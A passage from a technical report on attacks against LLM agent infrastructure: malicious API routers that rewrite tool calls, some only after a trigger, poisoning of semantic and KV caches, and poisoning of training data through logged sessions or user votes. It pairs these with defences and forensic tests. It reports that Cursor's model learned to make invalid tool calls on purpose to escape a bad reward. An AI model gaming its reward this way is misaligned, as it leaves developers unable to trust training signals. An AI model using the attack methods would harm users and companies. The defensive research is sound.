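Two of the nine hid what they were doing. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other altered tool calls only when the agent was working without human approval on projects in particular programming languages. A short test would have missed both, and other routers in the sample may have had triggers that the researchers never set off.

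Nine out of 428 is about 2%, but this isn't a reliable estimate for routers in general. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source templates accounted for most of the free routers, and the study left out routers sold to large companies.

In October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues, in *What the Middleman Delivers*, sent coding and set-up questions to 20 routers that had English-language sites and accepted cards or PayPal. They confirmed no code injection in 3,332 responses. This result is compatible with the earlier study, because if 2.1% of routers injected code, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about 65% of the time (0.979²⁰ ≈ 0.65). Wu and colleagues also sent standalone questions with no secrets and didn't execute any commands, so they wouldn't have set off a trigger that waits for an autonomous session.

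The researchers did find that four routers returned tool calls although the request had forbidden them. There were 30 such calls, 24 of them from one router. The calls named a harmless dummy tool, and none appeared when the researchers repeated the test. A router that loses a setting while converting a request between formats could produce the same result, so this isn't good evidence of an attack. It does show that an agent's software shouldn't assume that a ban on tool calls will reach the model.

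For one question, the official API reported 36 input tokens, while three routers reported about 4,400. A hidden system prompt of some 4,000 tokens could explain the difference, but so could routers inflating their counts. At one of the three routers, the account balance showed that customers paid for the extra tokens.

Wu and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the routers' answers with that of the official models. In the first round, seven of ten cheap routers and two of ten other routers differed noticeably on at least one model. A router might have substituted a cheaper model, but changes to the instructions or settings could also explain the difference.

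### Honest routers with stolen keys or weak passwords

Liu and colleagues also investigated how traffic can reach an attacker through a router whose operator means no harm. In one test, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Others used the key to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The owner of a leaked key may be able to read the conversations of strangers who use it.

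For the second study, the researchers set up poorly protected routers as decoys on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and other people then built them into working routes for agents. The decoys processed about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so a changed command would have run immediately.

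These sessions came from people who ended up on an insecure route, so the 91% doesn't describe coding agents in general. Still, none of these users chose to connect to the researchers' servers, and they had no way to know that they were connected.

### Three defences on the agent's side

Liu and colleagues examined four agent frameworks and found that none checked whether a response had been changed in transit. They also tested three defences that a user can add without the provider's help. The first, a policy gate, blocks commands that download from unapproved websites or install unapproved software packages. The second, anomaly screening, scores each tool call by how suspicious it looks. The third is an append-only log of requests and responses, which can't block anything but helps an investigator find out which sessions went through a bad router.

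The results, as *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports them from the full paper, were:

| Defence | Changed commands caught | Swapped software packages caught | Attacks with a trigger caught | Harmless calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | Records only | Records only | Records only | – |

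The policy gate looks nearly perfect because the attacks in this test didn't try to avoid it. It missed every attack that used an approved website or a script already on the machine. The anomaly screen's detection rate depends heavily on how many false alarms the operator will accept. With a false alarm limit of 1%, it caught 43.5% of the changed commands and almost none of the swapped packages. All these figures come from synthetic examples that the researchers generated.

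A list of approved supplier accounts could protect the payments agent, but it should be kept outside the orchestration layer so that an attacker who controls that layer can't edit it. A gate for shell commands wouldn't help, because a transfer to the wrong account is an ordinary use of the payment tool.

### The LiteLLM compromise and Mercor

In March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers install software, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The first appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Some sources give the date as 27 March, probably because LiteLLM last updated its notice then.

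Accounts also differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, a cyber alert, says PyPI didn't quarantine them until 13:38 UTC, about three hours after the upload. LiteLLM's advice covers installations up to 16:00 UTC, and an operator checking old systems is safer using this longer window.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), traced the likely cause of the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that ran whenever LiteLLM built a new version. By their account, the build system hadn't fixed which version of Trivy to use, so it picked up a compromised one. The scanner ran in the same environment used for publishing, so it could read the permanent passwords stored there for releasing software. The attackers used those passwords to publish their own versions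 of LiteLLM.

Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* instead attributes the incident to dependency confusion, in which an attacker gets a build system to install a malicious package by giving it a familiar name. LiteLLM's account is more credible on this point because LiteLLM investigated its own build system.

The malicious versions searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to an outside server. Both versions had malicious code in the file that runs LiteLLM's router, so the attackers could in principle have altered requests and responses too. LiteLLM reports credential theft but no altered traffic. Customers who used its cloud service or official container image weren't affected.

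One victim was Mercor, a company that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor had confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have the data. The Record reported the amount as hundreds of gigabytes, while TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reported more than four terabytes. Mercor hadn't confirmed either figure when these reports appeared.

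The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists biometric data and screenshots from contractors' computers among the exposed material, and reports at least seven class-action lawsuits. Meta paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data.

All of this concerns stolen or exposed data, and none of it is evidence that anyone altered the data Mercor supplied. Stealing data requires only read access, but poisoning a training set requires write access or a way to replace files before delivery. The attackers may have had such access, since the malicious code collected every credential it could find. Mercor's customers could rule out later changes to a dataset by comparing its hashes with those recorded before 24 March.

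### Attested routers

Xie and colleagues propose a router, AEGIS, whose operator can't read or change the traffic. It relies on an enclave, an isolated part of a computer that even the machine's administrator can't look into. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program the enclave is running. The program appears in it as a measurement, which is a hash of its code. A connection works like this:

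1. The router's operator publishes the source code of the small program that will handle the traffic. The user, or the user's coding agent, reviews the code, builds it and records its measurement.
2. Before each session, a program on the user's machine asks the enclave for an attestation. The attestation must contain the recorded measurement, a fresh random number and the certificate of the current connection.
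3. If all three match, the user's machine sends the prompt. Otherwise it sends nothing.
4. The enclave forwards the prompt unchanged to a provider on a fixed list and returns the response unchanged. The rest of the router handles accounts and billing, and sees only things like token counts and timing.

In tests, four kinds of router attack (changed commands, swapped packages, triggered changes and copied secrets) worked on an ordinary router, but AEGIS blocked them all. AEGIS added 5.7 milliseconds to small requests, including about 2 from the enclave. This delay is negligible next to a model call of about a second.

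The protection depends on the review in the first step, because an attestation proves only which program is running, not that it is harmless. The part to review is only 851 lines long. When Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in it, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. This is encouraging, but a skilled attacker might hide a fault better than the researchers did.

The operator can still choose which account pays for a request, refuse service, and see the size and timing of encrypted messages, from which an observer can sometimes reconstruct parts of the text. Xie and colleagues don't cover physical attacks on the hardware or a dishonest provider. The more important gap for an investigation of poisoning is that an attacker who controls the agent's own server can submit a false prompt and the enclave will deliver it unchanged, because AEGIS only protects traffic between the agent's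 software and the provider.

### Signed responses

The provider could also sign each response, much as mail servers sign emails. Liu and colleagues suggest a signature that covers the model's name, the full tool call, and a random number from the agent's software. If a router changes an account number, the signature no longer matches and the software can refuse the payment. The random number prevents a router from reusing an old response. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) describes a version that signs only the parts of a response that lead to actions, and reports deploying it on a widely used router.

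A signature on the response doesn't show whether someone changed the request. A router could insert the false bank notice into the prompt and return the provider's authentic answer. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signing a record that contains hashes of both the request and the response, so the user can check that the response belongs to the request they sent. Trusted services that need to change a request on the way can add their own signed receipts.

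Guan says the signature doesn't prove which weights produced the answer, that the provider added no hidden prompt, or that the signer is honest. Signing also doesn't stop a router from copying secrets. It works only if providers take part, and Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls when they published in April 2026. The software that checks the signatures has to run somewhere the attacker can't change it.

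*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) addresses the related problem that routers write the records that explain and bill their own choices. In its design, an attested program signs a record of the route, price, usage and complete response. The usage figure still comes from the provider, so the signature protects it from later changes but can't show that it was right.

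### Logs outside the layer

A log is much more useful if the orchestration layer can add entries but can't change old ones. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes such a log for agents. Each entry records things like the action the model proposed, any human approval, what actually ran, and hashes of the sources the agent retrieved. It also contains a hash of the previous entry, so the entries form a chain.

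After a set number of entries, the recorder combines their hashes into a single hash, Mₜ. It then computes

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

where H is the hash function, ‖ joins two values end to end, and Rₜ₋₁ is the result for the previous batch. The recorder publishes Rₜ on a public blockchain. If an attacker later edits an entry in that batch, its hash changes, and with it Mₜ and Rₜ, so the log no longer matches the published value.

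The system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry in its tests, as the mathematics predicts. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 events in batches of 100 cost $2.30. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider chained entries on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, so a company that only wants to check its own agent doesn't need a blockchain.

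The published hash can reveal a change but can't restore the original, so the company also needs a copy of the log on another machine. Without that copy, an attacker could rewrite the entries added since the last published batch, up to about 100 in this example.

No such log can guarantee that the entries the layer writes after the attacker takes control are true, or that the recorder received every event. An attacker could send a payment to one account and log a different one. The investigator also needs records that the layer didn't write, such as the bank's statement, the mail server's log and the provider's usage report.

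### Separate credentials

After the March attack, LiteLLM began to separate testing, security scans and publishing, and to replace its permanent passwords with ones that expire quickly. The same approach works for agents. The orchestration layer's key should let it request answers from the model but not fine-tune it or change the registry. A separate account should deploy checkpoints, and the account that writes the log shouldn't be able to delete from it. The second and third deployments in the reach table differ in whether permissions are separated this way.

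Separation doesn't take away the permissions the layer needs for its normal work. Someone who controls the payments agent's layer can still read every prompt, save false memories and request payments. Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen copy works, but an attacker who is still inside the layer can use the next one.

The company could have a separate service send the money, with its own login and its own list of supplier accounts. The orchestration layer could then only request payments, and the service would reject any account not on its list, whether the number came from a poisoned memory, a malicious router or the layer itself. The company would still have to find and remove the false memories from the store after regaining control of the layer.

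## How caches are poisoned and how to test them

Deleting the false bank notice from long-term memory doesn't empty the caches. A semantic cache may still hold an answer with the wrong account number, and a KV cache may still hold keys and values the model computed while the notice was in its prompt. Whether these entries can do harm depends mainly on what has to match before the system reuses them.

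Ordinary prefix caching has the strictest rule for reuse, which is that the prompt must begin with exactly the same tokens. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so reusing them under this rule leaves the answer unchanged. *CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the providers that share caches this way. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacks a looser kind of cache, but concludes that an attacker can't change answers through prefix caching without privileged access to the system.

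That argument fails if the cache returns the wrong entry, the system reuses an entry after different text, or someone changes a stored entry.

### Wrong matches

vLLM finds cached blocks by their hashes, and two different texts occasionally get the same hash, which is called a collision. Until version 0.7.2, vLLM used the hash function built into the Python programming language. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025) explains that Python 3.12 turned one ingredient of these hashes into a constant, which made them predictable. Someone who knew a prompt in use could in principle find a different text with the same hash and send it first. vLLM would then answer the real prompt with keys and values from the attacker's text.

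Version 0.7.2 of vLLM fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-25183, by starting the hashes from a value that changes each time vLLM runs. Collisions can still happen by chance, but the advisory estimates that they would affect one in a trillion requests with a cache of 50,000 messages. It rates the severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10, and describes no actual attack. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists no workaround, so operators of older versions have to upgrade. The advisory named SHA-256, a cryptographic hash, as the safest choice, although it is slower and uses more memory. It has been the default since version 0.11, according to vLLM's *prefix caching* notes.

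Collisions in a semantic cache are harder to prevent, because such a cache is supposed to match questions with different wording. It turns each question into an embedding and returns a saved answer when the similarity to an earlier question passes a threshold. A lower threshold produces more matches, and more wrong ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, put a lower limit on the errors:

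P(answer is wrong, if returned) ≥ 1 − P(answer is right) / P(answer is returned)

Suppose a saved answer would be right for 2% of all incoming questions, but the cache returns it for 5%. At most 2 of those 5 percentage points can be correct, so at least 60% of the matches are wrong. These mistakes happen without an attack, but an attacker can also search for them.

In an attack called CacheAttack, the attacker writes a harmful request and adds a string of tokens that moves its embedding close to that of a question the victim is likely to ask. The system answers the request and saves the answer. When the victim asks the expected question, the cache returns the answer to the attacker's request. The attacker has to share the cache with the victim and guess what the victim will ask, but never edits the cache directly.

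In tests with 50 ordinary questions, the cache returned the planted entry 86.9% of the time, and 81.1% of the questions received a response with the attacker's content. The match rates were 81% on a semantic cache from Amazon's cloud service and 88% on one from Microsoft's. The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the cache uses, although knowing it helps. Attacks prepared on one small embedding model matched 92% to 94% of the time on that model and 50% to 87% of the time on another.

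They also built a share-trading agent with a semantic cache. When a user asked for investment advice based on recent news, the cache returned a planted response containing an order to sell 5,000 shares, and the order went through on the user's account. This is a single demonstration, but something similar could happen to the payments agent.

Adding a secret salt to every question before computing its embedding lowered the match rate by at most 21 percentage points. Giving each user a separate cache stops attacks between users, but users no longer benefit from each other's questions.

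*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the answer as well as the question. When a new question matches a saved one, a small model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and the cache returns the saved answer only if its first 20 tokens are similar enough in meaning. An attacker can word the request freely, but the response has to contain the harmful content, so it usually differs from the genuine answer from the start.

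The table shows how often the cache returned a successfully planted answer to the victim. In the last three attacks, the attacker's request contains the victim's own question plus something extra:

| Attack | No defence | Filter for unnatural wording | Language model as judge | LaCache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CacheAttack | 80% | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| Question plus an order to print the harmful answer | 91% | 87% | 47% | 4% |
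| Question plus an order to ignore it and print the harmful answer | 95% | 93% | 44% | 1% |
| Question plus false background information | 97% | 97% | 87% | 14% |
| Harmless rewordings still answered from the cache | 100% | 95% | 99% | 93% |

The check takes about 69 milliseconds, and the researchers estimate that the cache keeps 73% to 97% of its computing savings. They also prove that LaCache detects attacks with high probability if the harmful answer differs clearly and early from the genuine one. An attack that asked for the correct answer first and the harmful content afterwards succeeded in 17% of attempts.

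A false account number is probably a bad case for LaCache. "The supplier's account number is" would begin both the true and the false answer, and two sentences that differ only in a number tend to have similar embeddings. In the supplier case there may not be a collision, because a colleague who asks for the account number is asking the same question the agent answered that morning. The simplest protection is to keep answers like this out of the semantic cache and look the number up each time.

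### Influence that outlasts the deleted text

Requiring an exact prefix match limits how much a server can reuse. If two prompts contain the same company handbook but have different first lines, the server must process the handbook twice. Some newer systems therefore store keys and values for pieces of text and reuse them wherever the same piece appears, which researchers call position-independent reuse. Others store the keys and values of past responses and load them for similar questions.

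Both designs separate a text from what came before it. Suppose R₁ is the false bank notice and R₂ is a harmless sentence the agent wrote after reading it, such as "this supplier's invoices arrive on the first of the month". The model computed the keys and values for R₂ with R₁ in view. Zhu and colleagues call this the conditioned cache, and call the result of processing R₂ by itself the plain cache. The difference between them is

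Δ(R₂) = C_cond(R₂) − C_plain(R₂)

R₂ has the same words in both, so the difference comes only from R₁. Deleting the notice and its keys and values does not remove Δ. This is harmless in an exact-prefix cache, because the server uses the entries for R₂ only when R₁ comes before it. In a cache that drops R₁ but reuses the entries for R₂, the notice can still affect later answers after its text is gone.

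Zhu and colleagues tested an attack on a store of past responses, using three open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters. An attacker with ordinary chat access gets the model to reason to a wrong answer and then write a shorter response that states it. The system discards the reasoning and keeps the response with its conditioned cache. When the next user asked the exact question the attacker had prepared for, the attack succeeded in 40% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the task. When the next user asked a different but related question, it succeeded in 16% to 46%.

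These figures overstate the hidden influence, because the retained response openly contains the wrong answer and would mislead some models by itself. A more informative test kept the response the same and changed only its cache. The conditioned cache produced the attacker's result more often than the plain one for every model and task, with the widest gap in programming. When the researchers changed the target in the discarded reasoning, the model's preferences moved towards the new target, so the leftover influence was specific to the target. The test with related questions probably favours the attacker too, because the store seems to have held only poisoned entries, with no ordinary ones to compete.

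A prompt-injection detector flagged only 1% of the retained responses. This low rate is to be expected, because the detector looks for malicious instructions and the responses contained only wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest inspecting everything that contributed to a cache entry, including the discarded reasoning, but they didn't test how well that works.

HijackKV attacks position-independent reuse. The attacker sends the server a short string of optimised tokens followed by a text that many people use, such as a company's FAQ. The attacker's string affects the keys and values that the server stores for the FAQ. When another user's prompt includes the same FAQ, the server reuses those keys and values, even though the prompt contains nothing the attacker wrote.

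Zhang and colleagues tested this with three open-weight models of eight billion parameters each, four sets of questions and four ways of reusing entries. They report an average success rate of 94%, which matches how often the model's answer changed at all. Across the same 48 combinations, the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time on average.

The attacker in those tests had a copy of the victim's model on which to optimise the string. When the researchers optimised the string on one model and used it on six others, those models gave the attacker's answer in only 9% to 46% of cases. An unoptimised paragraph of false information placed before the shared text worked 23.5% of the time. This last figure is more relevant to the supplier case, because an email is plain text and its sender can't optimise anything.

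These systems usually recompute some of the reused tokens to keep answers accurate. On one set of questions, the attack succeeded 85% to 94% of the time when 10% of those tokens were recomputed, and 31% to 49% of the time when half were. In a separate test of stronger defences, the attack still succeeded about 12% of the time when the server recomputed 80%, a level at which reuse saves little computation.

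The attacker also has to act early, because a server that already has a clean entry for the shared text may not store the attacker's version. Systems that process each document by itself before storing it are less exposed, because no earlier text can influence the entry. Both studies used mostly small models and systems that reuse entries outside their original context, so their success rates don't apply to the exact-prefix caches at the large providers. An operator who runs a model server needs to know which kind of cache it uses, since an add-on installed for speed can change that.

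### Tampering with stored entries

An attacker who can write to the cache can poison it directly, without tricking the system into storing anything. Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, assume an attacker who can read and change keys and values in storage or moving between machines. They asked four models of different sizes to explain how to make espresso. Partway through each answer, they replaced part of the cache with entries from an explanation of how stars live and die.

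The answer drifted from coffee to the stars in 64 of 324 configurations, all of which swapped the cache in every layer of the model. The settings imply 108 such configurations, so about 59% of the full swaps worked. Some answers changed subject at once, one continued about coffee for roughly 800 tokens first, and others collapsed into repetition. Because the test used only one pair of topics, it shows that the attack can work but is weak evidence of how often it would. Someone with this much access could usually change the prompt or the response more easily, but swapping the cache leaves the logged prompt unchanged.

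A flipped bit in memory can also change a cache entry. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses one row of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Researchers have shown this on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models. The attacker would need to run a program on the same GPU as the victim's model server.

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, simulated such an attack on a cache block that many users share. They flipped the bits in software, because nobody has yet shown how to hit a chosen block of this kind physically. Each cached number has 16 bits, and depending on which bit they flipped, between 20% and 92% of requests sharing the block got a different answer. For 13 of the 16 bit positions, nearly all the altered answers still read normally, with changes such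 as "Oxygen" in place of "Helium". Requests that didn't use the block were unaffected. The error didn't fade over the next 100 requests, and the server kept the damaged block throughout.

The attacker can't choose what the altered answer says, so this attack is a poor way to plant a bank account number. vLLM's maintainers declined a proposed patch because they didn't consider the attack plausible in current deployments. But an accidental memory fault could have the same effect, which is a reason to consider the defence even without an attacker.

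That defence is a checksum, a hash of the block's contents that the server records when it completes the block and checks before each reuse. It caught all 120 flipped bits in the test and raised no false alarms in 3,000 normal requests. It had no measurable effect on speed, but the test handled one request at a time on a machine whose processors share memory, and the slowdown would probably be greater in other setups. A checksum would also catch a swapped block, unless the attacker can replace the recorded hash too. It can't catch HijackKV or the attack by Zhu and colleagues, because the server computes the poisoned entries itself, so their checksums are correct.

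### Listing and recomputing the entries

If the payments agent keeps using the wrong account after the company has cleaned its memory, the investigator needs a list of everything the caches have stored since the email arrived. Each entry should include the model version, the customer or salt it belongs to, any copies on other machines, and the full text that came before it. Without that text, nobody can tell whether the email influenced the entry. Caches often store hashes instead of text, so the investigator may have to reconstruct the prompts from a request log, preferably one that the orchestration layer couldn't edit.

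The list should also include later entries whose prompts drew on suspect entries. An answer from a poisoned cache may have gone into a new prompt after the email was gone, and the server will have cached that prompt too.

The next step is to copy the cache before sending it any test questions. Zhang and colleagues note in their HijackKV work that a test question can add, refresh or push out entries, so careless testing can destroy the evidence or replace a poisoned entry with a clean one.

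The investigator can then run the same checkpoint on a separate server with caching switched off, process the recorded text again, and compare the new keys and values with the stored ones:

D = ‖C_stored − C_fresh‖ / ‖C_fresh‖

The double bars stand for the size of a set of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. D is 0 if the two sets are identical, but it may be slightly above 0 even for a clean entry because GPUs don't always round the same calculation the same way. The investigator therefore first has to recompute entries known to be clean several times under the same conditions and use the largest D as the tolerance.

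For a cache that reuses text outside its original context, one comparison isn't enough. The investigator needs fresh values from the full original text, and also from the retained text alone:

| State of the entry | Compared with the full original text | Compared with the retained text alone |
|---|---|---|
| No text came before it | Match | Match |
| Earlier text left an influence | Match | No match |
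| Someone changed the entry, or the memory had a serious fault | No match | No match |
| The cache returned an entry for some other text | No match | No match |

An operator who makes only the first comparison would pass every entry that HijackKV creates. A mismatch in that comparison doesn't prove tampering, since a falsified request log or the wrong checkpoint would also produce one. D combines millions of numbers into one, so a single flipped bit can easily stay below the tolerance. Only a checksum taken when the server created the block would reliably catch such a flip.

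Cached entries in these systems normally differ from entries computed from the retained text alone, so a mismatch is weak evidence of poisoning. When Zhang and colleagues put different texts before the same passage, its keys typically changed by about 50% and its values by about 25%. They suggest refusing to reuse entries that deviate too far, but they didn't test this. Because ordinary deviations are so large, it could be hard to find a threshold that catches poison without rejecting much of the cache.

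A better way to judge the difference is by its effect on the model's output. The investigator asks the same question with the stored entry and with a fresh one, and records the probability that the model gives to each possible next token or answer. The total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities is

TV = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

where P comes from the stored entry and Q from the fresh one. It ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap.

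In an invented example, the question is where to pay the supplier. With the stored entry, the model gives a probability of 0.70 to the attacker's account, 0.25 to the genuine one and 0.05 to anything else. With the fresh entry, the probabilities are 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03. The total variation distance (TV) is ½ × (0.66 + 0.68 + 0.02) = 0.68. If clean entries never differed by more than 0.01 in the same test, rounding can't explain this difference, and the shift towards the attacker's account suggests that the bank notice caused it.

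This test can miss a poisoned entry if the investigator asks the wrong questions. An entry that affects only payments to one supplier may look clean when the investigator asks about invoices in general. Customers of a hosted model can't compare keys and values because the provider doesn't let them access the cache.

### Replaying requests with and without the cache

Replay needs less access. The investigator runs the recorded request several times with the suspect cache in place, then several times with caching off, keeping the model, prompt and settings the same. The cached runs should come first or use the saved copy of the cache, because turning caching off may clear it.

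If the agent chooses the wrong account in 17 of 20 runs with the cache and in none without it, the cache is almost certainly responsible. If it chooses the wrong account about equally often with and without the cache, the account number is reaching the model some other way, most likely through text still in the prompt. A replay with an empty memory and a clean inbox can test that.

On a well-controlled server, even small differences between answers can be informative. Yamamoto and Matsuura ran 60 trials with no flipped bits and random token choice switched off, and every answer matched its baseline exactly. But with position-independent reuse, answers change even without an attack. In one of Zhang and colleagues' HijackKV tests, ordinary reuse with no recomputation lowered a model's accuracy from 73% to 58%. The investigator should therefore also replay some unrelated requests and look for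 errors that favour the attacker.

With vLLM, an investigator can test the prefix cache by keeping the prompt and changing only the salt, which makes the server ignore the old entries without changing what the model reads. Changing the prompt is a less conclusive test. In *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, a vLLM user reports that a slight change to the system prompt ended a run of repetitive output, and suspects the prefix cache. The cache may be the cause, but a new prompt can also change the model's answer when the cache is working correctly.

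### Checking who shares a cache

To find out whether other people could have received a poisoned entry, the operator can test with harmless markers. This requires two accounts that the operator controls, ideally one for each customer group that is supposed to be separate:

1. From the first account, send a long, meaningless text that nobody else would have sent.
2. Send it again from the same account to confirm that the server cached it.
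3. Send it from the second account and check whether the server reuses the entry.
4. Send a different new text from the second account, to see what a request without reuse looks like.

Some providers report how many tokens were cached with each response, which makes the result easy to read. Otherwise the operator must rely on response times, which are noisier. In Zhang and colleagues' early experiments for HijackKV, a single timed query was 81% accurate at identifying whether a text was cached, and up to five attempts recognised 95% of the cached texts. Each repetition needs a new marker, because the second account's first request may put the text in that account's own cache.

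To test a semantic cache, the first account can store a code word as the answer to an invented question, such as one about an imaginary project. The second account then asks the same question, reworded. If it receives the code word, the two accounts share the cache. To test for position-independent reuse, the marker should follow a different opening line in each account, because the exact-prefix test would miss this kind of sharing.

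Reuse in step 3 is strong evidence that the accounts share cache entries. A lack of reuse is weaker evidence that they don't, because a large service may have sent the two requests to different machines. The operator should therefore repeat the test at different times, using only their own texts. Wu and colleagues describe how attackers use the same signals to work out what other people have typed.

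Separate caches limit how far a poisoned entry can spread, but they don't remove it, and they slow responses. Wu and colleagues found that with a 10,000-token prompt on one small model, the first word of the answer took up to 14 times as long to appear without cache sharing.

### What a flush removes

Flushing a cache deletes all its entries, and the server then computes new ones as requests arrive. Once the operator has saved a copy for the investigation, flushing is usually quicker than testing every entry. It rids the cache of poisoned entries if the operator flushes every server and every other stored copy, the attacker can no longer write to the cache, and the poisoned text no longer appears in any prompt. The operator can check that the flush worked by repeating an old request and confirming that the server reuses no cached entries.

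Restarting the model server often doesn't clear a poisoned cache. Some systems save keys and values to disk or to a shared storage service and load them again after a restart. A semantic cache is usually a separate database that a restart doesn't clear. Restoring either one from a backup made while the email was in the inbox would bring the poison back.

With hosted models, the customer generally has to wait for the old entries to expire or make them unreachable. Waiting isn't always enough, because OpenAI sets only a minimum lifetime for its newer models' entries, and an agent that sends the same prompt every few minutes can keep an Anthropic entry from expiring. Adding a new line of text at the start of the prompt works immediately, because an exact-prefix cache can't match anything after it. This doesn't work with position-independent reuse, which ignores how the prompt begins.

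The problem more often returns because the poisoned text is still stored somewhere else. If the bank notice remains in long-term memory, the next session will put it in a prompt and the server will cache it again in normal operation. The agent may also have copied an answer from the semantic cache into a note or summary, which flushing the caches won't delete. The company should therefore stop the agent, remove the notice and everything derived from it, flush the caches, and only then restart the agent.

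## How poisoned agent data reaches the model's weights

Suppose the company has removed the false bank notice from memory and flushed the caches, but someone in finance worries that the model itself has learned the new account number. That could have happened only if a training process used something the attacker had influenced, or if someone replaced or edited the checkpoint. The email doesn't change the weights no matter how often the agent reads it, unless the model uses test-time training.

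So the company needs to find out who trains on its agent's sessions. It could be the company itself, the model's provider or the vendor of the agent software. The checkpoint's date also helps. If the agent still runs on a checkpoint finished before the email arrived, and nobody has altered the file, the notice isn't in the weights.

### From a logged session to a new checkpoint

A session has to get through several steps before it can affect a later model:

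| Step | What happens | What can stop the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Software saves the email, the agent's actions and the user's reactions | Keeping sessions out of the training store, or labelling text from outsiders |
| Selection | A rule or a model picks the sessions to learn from | Waiting for the real outcome; limiting how many examples one user or sender can influence |
| Filtering | Guard models or people remove harmful and low-quality examples | Checking each action against what the user asked for |
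| Training | An algorithm adjusts the weights to fit the examples | Having too few poisoned examples to make a difference |
| Evaluation | The developer tests the new checkpoint | A test that happens to include the attacker's trigger |
| Deployment | The model server loads the checkpoint | Checking that the file is the one the developer approved; going back to the old one if something looks wrong |

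The session with the wrong payment would probably pass selection, because the agent finished the task, the bank accepted the payment, and the clerk may have thanked the agent. A rule that selects completed tasks would count the session as a success. If the developer waited until the finance department had checked the month's payments, the session would count as a failure, and training on it with that label might make the model more careful.

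One session is unlikely to teach the model the account number, but many similar sessions might teach it a more general behavior, such as accepting new bank details from an email without checking with anyone. That would be harder to find, because a search for the account number would turn up nothing.

Poisoned examples can also enter at the selection step, when a developer buys or downloads a dataset. Mercor, a supplier of this kind of data, was breached, although there is no evidence that anyone altered the data.

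A backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), so evaluation rarely catches the backdoor.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor went from live sessions to a new Composer checkpoint in about five hours. Poisoned data could reach the weights by the same route, though nobody has reported such an attack.

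Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Software turns the users' responses into rewards, and reinforcement learning adjusts all the weights to strengthen behaviour that earned a high reward. Cursor then runs its own tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

The volume of data gives some protection. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and training needs large batches to make progress, so a single session has little influence. But new checkpoints are produced so quickly that if a user discovers a day later that the agent did something harmful, four or five of them may already build on the one that learned from that session.

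Discarding training examples can also have side effects. Cursor originally discarded sessions in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, because this avoided a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. A poison filter could cause a similar problem. If the developer deletes every session in which the agent obeyed a malicious email, the model never gets a bad reward for obeying one.

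It is unclear whether Cursor still trains this way. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) describes a newer model that learned from synthetic coding tasks and from short hints inserted where it had made mistakes. The article doesn't mention training on live sessions, but Cursor could be using them for updates between major versions.

### Votes from one user

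Many chat services let people mark an answer with a thumbs up or down, and some providers train on these votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single user could plant false information in a model only by asking questions and voting on the answers.

The attacker can't write the model's answers, but can word a request so that the model is about equally likely to make a true statement or a false one. The attacker then votes for the false one. The even odds matter because if the model always made the false statement, voting for it would do little to reinforce it.

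The provider later trains on the votes. The training method in these experiments, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, uses this formula for each answer:

r = log( P_new / P_old )

loss = 1 − σ( f × β × (r − z) )

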